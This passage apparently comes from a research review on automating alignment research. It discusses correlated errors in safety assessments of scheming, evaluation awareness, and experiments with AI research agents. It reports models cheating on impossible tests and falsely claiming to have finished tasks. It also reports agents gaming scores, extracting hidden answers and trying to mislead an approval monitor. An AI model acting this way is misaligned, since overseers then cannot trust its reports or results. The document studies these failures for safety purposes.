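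The evidence for these reasons varies. The experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues with human raters have flaws but give some support to the point about approval. A company can partly control the amount of research, since it can refuse to rely on more than its staff can review. The point about arguments that nobody can follow is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than similar human research, and they add that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily.

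The problem will probably grow when AI agents start to design the measures that other agents try to improve. People now choose measures such as the performance gap recovered, and they may find it harder to see the flaws in a measure that an AI system invented. All these difficulties can arise even if the AI systems are not deliberately sabotaging the research. Sabotage would make errors even harder to find.

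### How often models cheat in tests

Bowkis and colleagues support their case with tests of two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In both tests the programming task was impossible, so the only honest response was to admit failure.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests that scored its code 45% of the time. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report, gives further results:

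| Model | Cheating rate with ordinary instructions | Cheating rate when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

An explicit instruction greatly reduced cheating by Opus 4.7 but did not eliminate it. The smaller differences between models may not mean much. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model. If so, 37.5% and 45% differ by only three attempts.

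Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 and found that it falsely said it had finished its task in 29% of samples. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 7%, according to *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Such figures depend heavily on what the testers count as deception. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that a stricter definition reduced an earlier model's rate on an impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%.

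Models have an unusually strong reason to cheat on impossible tasks, and they cheat much less often in everyday work. OpenAI checked real coding tasks from its own employees for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in about 0.25% of tasks. This was more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card confirms that the newer model is more likely to go beyond what users intend.

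One of OpenAI's examples was making up research results. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists invented input data and citations of sources the model had not consulted. At a rate of one in 400, a research program that gave its agents 10,000 tasks would have to find about 25 cases of serious misconduct of some kind. That number excludes honest mistakes of interpretation, such as the one in the honesty experiment.

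## Can sound studies add up to a wrong safety verdict?

Even if reviewers caught every mistake in every alignment study, a company could still misjudge whether its next model is safe. Each study's result may have a small, accurately reported chance of being misleading. Someone has to combine the results to reach a verdict, and if those chances are correlated, all the results may be misleading at once.

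### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues call the combined verdict an overall safety assessment (OSA). In the plan they examine, it is an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming. The estimate should be calibrated, meaning that if many models were each given a 95% chance of not scheming, about 95% of them would not be scheming. If the new agent will do alignment research, the OSA must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the agent that comes after it.

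An OSA can be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. It can also be a risk report or one expert's judgement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

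The OSA matters more than any single paper because the company acts on it by releasing the model and using that model to work on the next OSA.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real example. One of the eight main claims in its section on misalignment is that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the new models, and the new models' test results. The earlier models' clean record and the new models' clean test results would both be weaker evidence if Anthropic's models were good at hiding misbehaviour. Anthropic argues elsewhere in the report that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, and lists the chance that it is wrong about this as a limitation.

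### Where correlated errors come from

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to the AI agents, the human reviewers and the research process.

Agents built on one model tend to make the same mistakes, so having copies of it repeat a study would not remove them. Models from different companies share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from separate research.

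*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The models tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction. In one comparison, averaging all 15 did not reduce this bias, whereas independent errors would have shrunk almost fourfold. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, finds more overlap between models that share a developer or architecture, and between models that are individually more accurate. None of these experiments involved alignment research, and some of the overlap may come from the questions themselves. Still, they suggest that switching to another company's model would remove only some of the shared errors.

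Human reviewers share biases too, especially if they work in the same place. When Anthropic assessed the risks of automating AI research in February 2026, it relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used a model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small number of people surveyed and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. A larger survey would fix the sample size, but it would not remove a bias shared by the whole staff. Outside reviewers are more independent, unless they depend on the company for their information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they could not have noticed evidence that Anthropic had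 overlooked.

The research process also introduces correlations, because studies share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

Tests of behaviour already share the doubtful assumption that a model acts the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. Anthropic used interpretability tools on Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The online writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

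People can read the same result differently depending on the assumption. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic agree that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or better at recognising tests.

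### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before seeing any evidence, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It runs ten studies, and all of them come out clean. Each study had a 90% chance of coming out clean if the model is not scheming, and a 30% chance if it is.

If the studies are independent, the company can multiply the probabilities:

- The model is not scheming and passes all ten: 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.279
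- The model is scheming and passes all ten: 0.2 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000012

The chance that the model is scheming is the second number divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.0004% (one in 240,000).

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption, for example that the model cannot tell when it is being tested. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, whether or not the model is scheming. If it is false, a scheming model behaves well in the tests, so each study comes out clean with probability 0.9 either way. The figure for a model that is not scheming stays at 0.279, but a scheming model now has two ways to pass:

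- The assumption is true and the model passes anyway: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000011
- The assumption is false and the model passes easily: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.0070

The chance of scheming is now 0.0070 / (0.0070 + 0.279), or about 2.4%. This is nearly 6,000 times higher than before, although the studies and their results are the same.

More studies of the same kind barely help:

| Clean studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% risk of a false shared assumption |
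|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 0.000000007% | 2.4% |

After the first few studies, almost the only way the model can still be scheming is if the assumption is false. In that case, another clean result is just as likely from a scheming model as from a safe one, so it provides no new information. Even a thousand clean studies would leave the chance of scheming at 2.4%.

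The company would do better to examine the assumption. If it reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, the ten studies it already has would bring the chance of scheming down to about 0.25%. Alternatively, one equally informative study that did not rely on the assumption would reduce the chance of scheming from 2.4% to about 0.8%.

The example is extreme because real studies usually depend only partly on a shared assumption. It also makes the problem look easier than it is by supplying the 10%. A real company would have to guess that number, and might not even know that the assumption existed. If the right figure were 30%, the chance of scheming would be about 7%.

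A published safety case shows how overlapping tests can make evidence look stronger than it is. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, partly because the model lacked situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances that it could act on. DeepMind ran eleven tests of this. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that nine of the eleven checked much the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. They counted about three distinct tests. If each clean test cut the odds of danger to a third, as in the invented example, eleven independent tests would divide those odds by 177,147, but three would divide them by only 27.

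### The recombination problem

Debate, iterated amplification and similar methods split a hard question into parts that people can judge. The parts are easy to recombine if they form a deductive argument, as in a mathematical proof, because the conclusion follows if every step is right. A judge in a debate may therefore need to check only the step that the two sides dispute.

An OSA is harder to reassemble from its parts because the judgements about them are probabilities. Suppose a safety argument needs ten claims to be true, and a judge correctly finds that each is 90% likely. If the claims are independent, there is a 35% chance that all ten are true. If they are either all true or all false, the chance is 90%. If exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one, the chance is zero. The judge gives the same ten answers in all three cases, so even perfect answers about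 the individual claims do not determine how likely it is that all ten are true.

The judge could also assess how the claims are related, but that is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. With 100 studies there are 4,950 pairs, and checking every pair can still miss links among larger groups. For example, if two people each toss a coin, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, or whether the two coins match. But any two of these facts together determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can be linked in the same way. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not would become unreliable at once. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods are not suitable for evaluating OSAs.

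Safety engineers have one rule for combining doubts that doesn't require claims to be independent. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) notes that if an argument needs several claims to be true, the doubt about the whole argument is never more than the sum of the doubts about each claim. Ten claims each held with 99.9% confidence leave at most 1% doubt, but at 90% confidence the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. The rule also doesn't cover ten studies that all support the same claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes working out the most confidence that each source of evidence could justify, but leaves open how to combine these limits for different kinds of evidence.

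### Partial remedies

Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which some safety engineers use to track correlations. These are diagrams of claims and results, with arrows showing which depend on which. In the invented example, an arrow would run from the shared assumption to each of the ten studies, and a computer could then calculate the 2.4%. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) uses such a network to calculate confidence in a safety case's main claim from confidence in the evidence.

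Someone still has to supply the arrows and the probabilities, and a network can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby find it useful to try out a range of probabilities, but they think people can seldom give credible values for all the ones a network needs. They cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence in safety arguments, five of them based on belief networks, and got implausible results from all 12 by changing the proposals' own examples. In their review of DeepMind's case, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues chose not to report numerical estimates of the strength of the evidence, partly because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been highly subjective.

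A separate team can look for unnoticed assumptions by arguing that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a countercase. It can succeed with only one strong argument, so the team can concentrate on whatever the original case depends on most. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote three countercases to DeepMind's case. In one, they argued that DeepMind had relied almost entirely on behavioural tests, when other industries would also expect evidence such as design analysis and operating experience.

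Varied methods help if they fail for different reasons. In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, despite concerns that the model's awareness of tests had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is different enough from a test to count as separate evidence, but the two are not fully independent, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would behave well in both.

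A company could also base its OSA on a few key studies, which would leave fewer correlations to work out. People could read all of these studies carefully, but if an AI agent chose them from thousands, the OSA would depend on that agent's judgement of what matters. The agent could leave out an awkward result without intending to deceive, because it shared the mistaken assumption that made the result look unimportant.

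Bowkis and colleagues suggest a variation they call compactification, in which an agent designs a small set of new studies to capture the lessons of a large body of research. A second agent reads only the new studies and tries to predict the original research's conclusions, and the first agent is scored on how accurate those predictions are. People would have much less to read, and the score would discourage the first agent from leaving out important findings. However, the score measures agreement with the original research, so an agent could score well by reproducing its mistakes.

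## What have AI agents achieved on alignment problems that can be scored?

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which teams of AI agents worked on alignment problems that a computer can score. The agents outscored human researchers in both, although the comparisons gave the agents an advantage. Some agents also cheated.

### Nine agents and one score

In the first experiment, Wen and colleagues had agents look for better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 1 if a method works as well as training on correct answers.

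The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times larger. Both are small, so an agent could train the strong model in under two hours and try many ideas. The three tasks were choosing the better of two chatbot answers, judging whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and judging whether a program was correct. For each task, the researchers held back two sets of test questions, one similar to the training data and one that was harder or came from a different source.

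Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23.

They then started nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, each in its own isolated workspace with code for training models and for the existing methods. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a separate server that held the right answers and returned a PGR. Nobody told them how to organise their work. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of steps had made the results worse because it pushed agents to run full experiments before trying their ideas in small tests.

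After five days, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat task. They had worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The improvement is large, but the comparison is uneven. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

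The agents could ask for a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test questions into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The method that scores best on one set of questions will usually do somewhat worse on new ones, so the best method's score of 0.97 probably overstates how well it works.

### How one of the methods works

One method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, tries to work out which of the weak model's labels are wrong. It has four steps:

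1. Before any training, ask the strong model which of two chat answers is better. Do this with several different wordings and with the answers in both orders.
2. Estimate how reliable the weak model is on each example, using clues such as its confidence and whether the strong model agrees with it.
3. Combine the two opinions into a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities. Then use its improved predictions to revise them, and train again.

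Suppose the strong model gives answer B an 80% chance, but the weak model has chosen A. If the weak model is right 60% of the time on examples like this, the combined chance of B is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%, so the method changes the label to B. If the weak model is right 90% of the time, the chance of B falls to about 31% and the method keeps A.

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, though a few seemed alien. They spent far less time understanding and checking the ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. This fits Leike's claim that judging research is easier than doing it, at least for research that can be scored.

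### Different starting points

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, one agent's prompt suggested interpretability tools and another's suggested weighting some training examples more heavily.

The researchers also ran nine agents without these directions. Those agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. They made slower progress and ended with a PGR a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

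In development trials, the agents did much worse when they worked from more detailed guidance, a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of these ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and the agents wasted computing time on them.

### Mixed results on new tasks and a larger model

The researchers then applied two of the methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, adjusting only their settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgement before training, and the strong model was much worse at judging programs than maths.

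A trial on a production model was less successful. The researchers used one method with Anthropic's own training systems to train Claude Sonnet 4 on people's preferences between chat answers. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation.

Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78, so nobody has reported how the 0.97 method would do on a production model. They think the trial failed because the untrained Sonnet model showed only weak preferences between answers, which gave the method little information for correcting the labels. They had prompted the model to answer with a single letter, A or B. They suspect that letting it reason first would help, but they did not test this.

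### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, from August 2026, was closer to the work that companies do before releasing a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Existing public benchmarks can measure all ten.

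Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, after four other agents had surveyed the research literature. Each agent chose a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, submitted it for scoring, and tried again. The agents shared their results and code on a forum and a leaderboard.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each worked like PGR, as the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had closed:

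closed fraction = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product). A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would average 60% but have a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to make progress on every benchmark.

Chen and colleagues added several safeguards:

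- The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions. A further benchmark remained hidden from them entirely, under a user account they could not read.
- Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system then froze the paper, so the agent could not change its explanation to suit the result.
- A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper.
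- A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. But for some failures, that benchmark was a different part of one the agents were already working on, which makes it a weaker test. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

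Chen and colleagues then tested the models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. This was a cleaner test because they had not used Petri to choose between methods. The trained models behaved better than the originals for almost every type of failure and length of conversation.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

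### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

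The main problem with this comparison is that the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents could try repeatedly. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct comparison.

The agents' result is also biased upward, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Suppose that all 150 methods have a true score of 50, and that random variation typically moves each measurement by about 5 points. The highest measurement will then be about 63. The best of a handful of human ideas benefits much less from luck.

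How large the agents' lead looks also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic compares averages: the agents closed 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' methods closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The best human and agent ideas for deception were also very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question, using its own neutral answers as training examples. The agent's version added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a stated fact was true, meant to teach the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything a user said.

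Starting from a human idea gave the agents no advantage. Chen and colleagues began each of 30 runs with one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the results were similar. On jailbreaks, they also gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents began with more variety, but lost it within about 20 methods and finished no better. Different starting points had helped a great deal in the weak-to-strong experiment, so their value seems to depend on the problem.

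### What higher scores did not guarantee

The agents' methods carried over to new tests largely because people had chosen several benchmarks for each failure. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model had become worse.

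Even with several benchmarks, the highest-scoring method did not always produce the safest model. Chen and colleagues used Petri to test deception after training with four methods, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. A mid-leaderboard method lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the mid-leaderboard method also achieved nearly all of the improvement. This is weak evidence that further optimization stops helping, because it covers only four methods for each of two failures, but it is a reason to check.

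The test for damage to general abilities could also miss large losses. It used only 200 to 300 questions per ability, so a method usually passed unless the model's score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues say the test rules out a collapse but does not show that the model is unharmed.

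A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a separate week-long run, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a larger model, GLM-4-32B. Their best acceptable method scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but was rejected because the model refused too many harmless requests, a problem involved in 69 of the run's 73 rejections. The researchers had expected this and set a limit in advance. Without it, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a much better safety score.

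### Training a more capable model

Most of the experiment used a capable model to improve much weaker ones. The plan for automated alignment research eventually requires weaker models to improve stronger ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

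This is an impressive result for so little data, but it covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce, and it was measured with the same kind of test whose score Sonnet 5 was working to improve. The difference in ability was also small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

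### How the agents cheated

Wen and colleagues found four kinds of cheating in the weak-to-strong experiment. Agents exploited accidental patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a maths problem usually being right. They kept the luckiest of many near-identical training runs. They used the scoring server to recover some of the hidden answers. On the coding task, they tested the programs by running them, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary.

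The researchers had tried to remove such opportunities in advance but had not predicted any of these four. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting how many scores an agent could request helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten requests over hundreds of hours of work.

In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on unfamiliar, harder test questions, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries, and that people need to inspect agents' methods as well as their results.

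Chen and colleagues measured how often agents cheated in their main experiment. AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating attempts in 39, or 2.4%. Some attempts fell into more than one category:

| Kind of cheating | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Making training data that imitated a benchmark | 10 |
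| Trying to mislead the monitor that approved methods | 8 |

None of the 39 became a final result. Only one reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because this figure includes only what the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspicious case, and the agents under review ran on the same model, so it may share their blind spots. The agents also tended to state their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a future agent might try harder.

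### From finding ideas to building metrics

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The two experiments support this for problems that already have a good way to score results. Agents can try hundreds of ideas cheaply, so it matters less whether each one is promising. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

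However, people did a lot of work before the agents started. In the second experiment, they chose the ten failures, inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each benchmark, and picked models with room to improve. The results show that agents are very good at optimizing a metric people built for them, but not that agents can decide what to measure.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also reports that current agents are not good enough at locating reward hacking.

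Three runs at Arcadia Impact, which has its own alignment team, show how much depends on the metric. In each, described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, four to six Claude agents worked for up to about 16 hours:

- In the first run, the agents taught a model some artificial concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had submitted more than ten near-identical attempts in the hope of a lucky score.
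- In the second, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The official test turned out to be too easy, so they designed harder ones for themselves. This was the most successful run.
- In the third, they had to gather evidence for a blog post, which an AI judge scored. The judge's scores varied at random, and the agents took to resubmitting the same text. They went back to doing so even after researchers asked them to try something new.

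The third task told the agents which conclusion to argue for, and this may have encouraged them to cheat. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the second run suggests that a score can distract agents from useful work.

There is also evidence that ideas remain a bottleneck when there is no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on Claude. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did so well in the second Anthropic experiment. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers rated the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and considered both clear rejections, though they knew that an AI system had written them, which could have biased the ratings.

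A larger study, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), supports the same conclusion. In a twelve-week project, 936 agents wrote and reviewed studies. They reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

Some of the most important alignment problems will also be harder to score. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves agents nothing to optimize. Other failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Each test would then take far longer than the researchers' 30-minute training runs, and alignment research could fall behind capabilities research.

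### Does PGR measure the right thing?

One objection to the first experiment is that PGR misses the hard part of supervising a superhuman system, since nobody would have the correct answers needed to calculate the score. Chen and colleagues, one of whom led the first experiment, list scalable oversight as a hard-to-supervise task and contrast it with failures that benchmarks can measure.

Burns and colleagues warned that the strong model in their own experiments had probably learned much of what it needed from human writing, and the same concern applies here. The label-correcting method depends on such knowledge, and a model may have none for a question that nobody has answered. The strong model in this experiment also had no apparent reason to hide what it knew, whereas a scheming model would have one.

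Anthropic replies that the problem is a first step. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train other agents to judge research that is harder to score. The method would have to carry over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. So far, one of the two methods the researchers tested failed to carry over from chat to coding, although both tasks had known answers.

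## Will skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

AI agents have done well on alignment problems that a computer can score, but most alignment research has no such score. Some developers hope that if they train AI systems on tasks that people or programs can check, such as maths, coding and small research problems, the skills will carry over to decisions that are hard to check, such as which experiment to run next or what its results imply. If this works, developers can train a system to make those decisions without being able to judge them well themselves.

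### True tasks and training proxies

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between the true task, which developers want an AI agent to do, and a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Predictions are easy to mark because a program can compare, for example, how often the agent predicted a model would admit its mistakes with how often it did in the test.

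Skill at predicting test results might carry over to designing experiments because both involve predicting how models behave. To predict well, the agent may have to learn what leads models to lie, which would also help it design a revealing experiment. But it learns only about the situations that the existing tests cover. If models recognise those tests and behave well in them, an agent could predict every result correctly without knowing how models behave outside them. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that a training proxy is no better than the alignment tests it is based on.

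They list three conditions for the approach to work, which in this example are:

1. Agents that get better at predicting the results of honesty tests also get better at designing honesty experiments.
2. This remains true when the agents move from training to real research, where they may have to study a new kind of model.
3. The agents keep their skill in real research. They could get worse at both predicting and designing when they meet unfamiliar models.

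Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the move from training to real research, because developers can keep training agents on the work they are doing. It is harder to show that performance on the proxy is related to performance on the true task at all.

### Why transfer is hard to confirm

Developers need a proxy because they can't reliably judge an agent's work on the true task. For the same reason, they can't reliably test the proxy by training an agent on it and checking whether that work improves.

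Suppose reviewers approve 90% of good experiment designs and 40% of bad ones. If 20% of an agent's designs are good, reviewers approve half of its designs. After the agent is trained on a proxy, the approval rate rises to 66%. This could mean that 52% of the designs are now good. It could also mean that the agent produces as many bad designs as before but makes them more convincing, so that reviewers approve 60% of them.

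Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. The first is to learn enough about generalization to predict when a skill will carry over. Carlsmith thinks experiments on models' behaviour could be very informative here, even if researchers understand little of what happens inside the models, provided the models are not scheming. The second is to get better at judging the true task, which is the aim of scalable oversight. With a reliable oversight method, developers would not strictly need to train on a proxy, but doing so and using the oversight method only to check the result might take fewer resources.

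### The argument from broader training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects skills to carry over as developers train models on a wider range of tasks. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared reinforcement learning with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and predicted other kinds poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and generalized much better. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, though it had never practised that task. He expects a similar improvement in reinforcement learning because it has expanded from simple tasks such as maths competitions to code and many other tasks.

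Patel suggested that Amodei would not emphasize verification so much if he really believed that models generalize. Amodei replied that Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He still had a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects AI to master the verifiable tasks but only some of the rest. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, an online commentary, mostly agrees with him but notes that models do worse on tasks they weren't trained on.

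Amodei gave no figures for this generalization, and his comparison with GPT-2 has a weakness. Researchers could tell that GPT-2 was generalizing because they could check its predictions against the actual next word in any text. Hard-to-supervise research has no comparable answer to check against, so a failure to generalize could go unnoticed.

Models are also good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues don't think this supports Amodei's view. People can tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models on feedback about writing itself. This explains the models' success better than transfer from maths or code does. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about how models will do on tasks where people's feedback is systematically wrong.

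Transfer could also get worse as models improve. A reader commenting on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) pointed out that mathematicians explain their proofs in ordinary language, so models have many examples connecting checkable work with clear explanation. There will be fewer such examples for work beyond what people can do.

### Experiments on transfer

The early experiments, such as the weak-to-strong work by Burns and colleagues, used only tasks with known answers. In studies of "easy-to-hard" generalization, researchers give a model correct answers to easy problems and test it on harder ones. This setup simulates a future in which people can still grade the easy problems in a subject.

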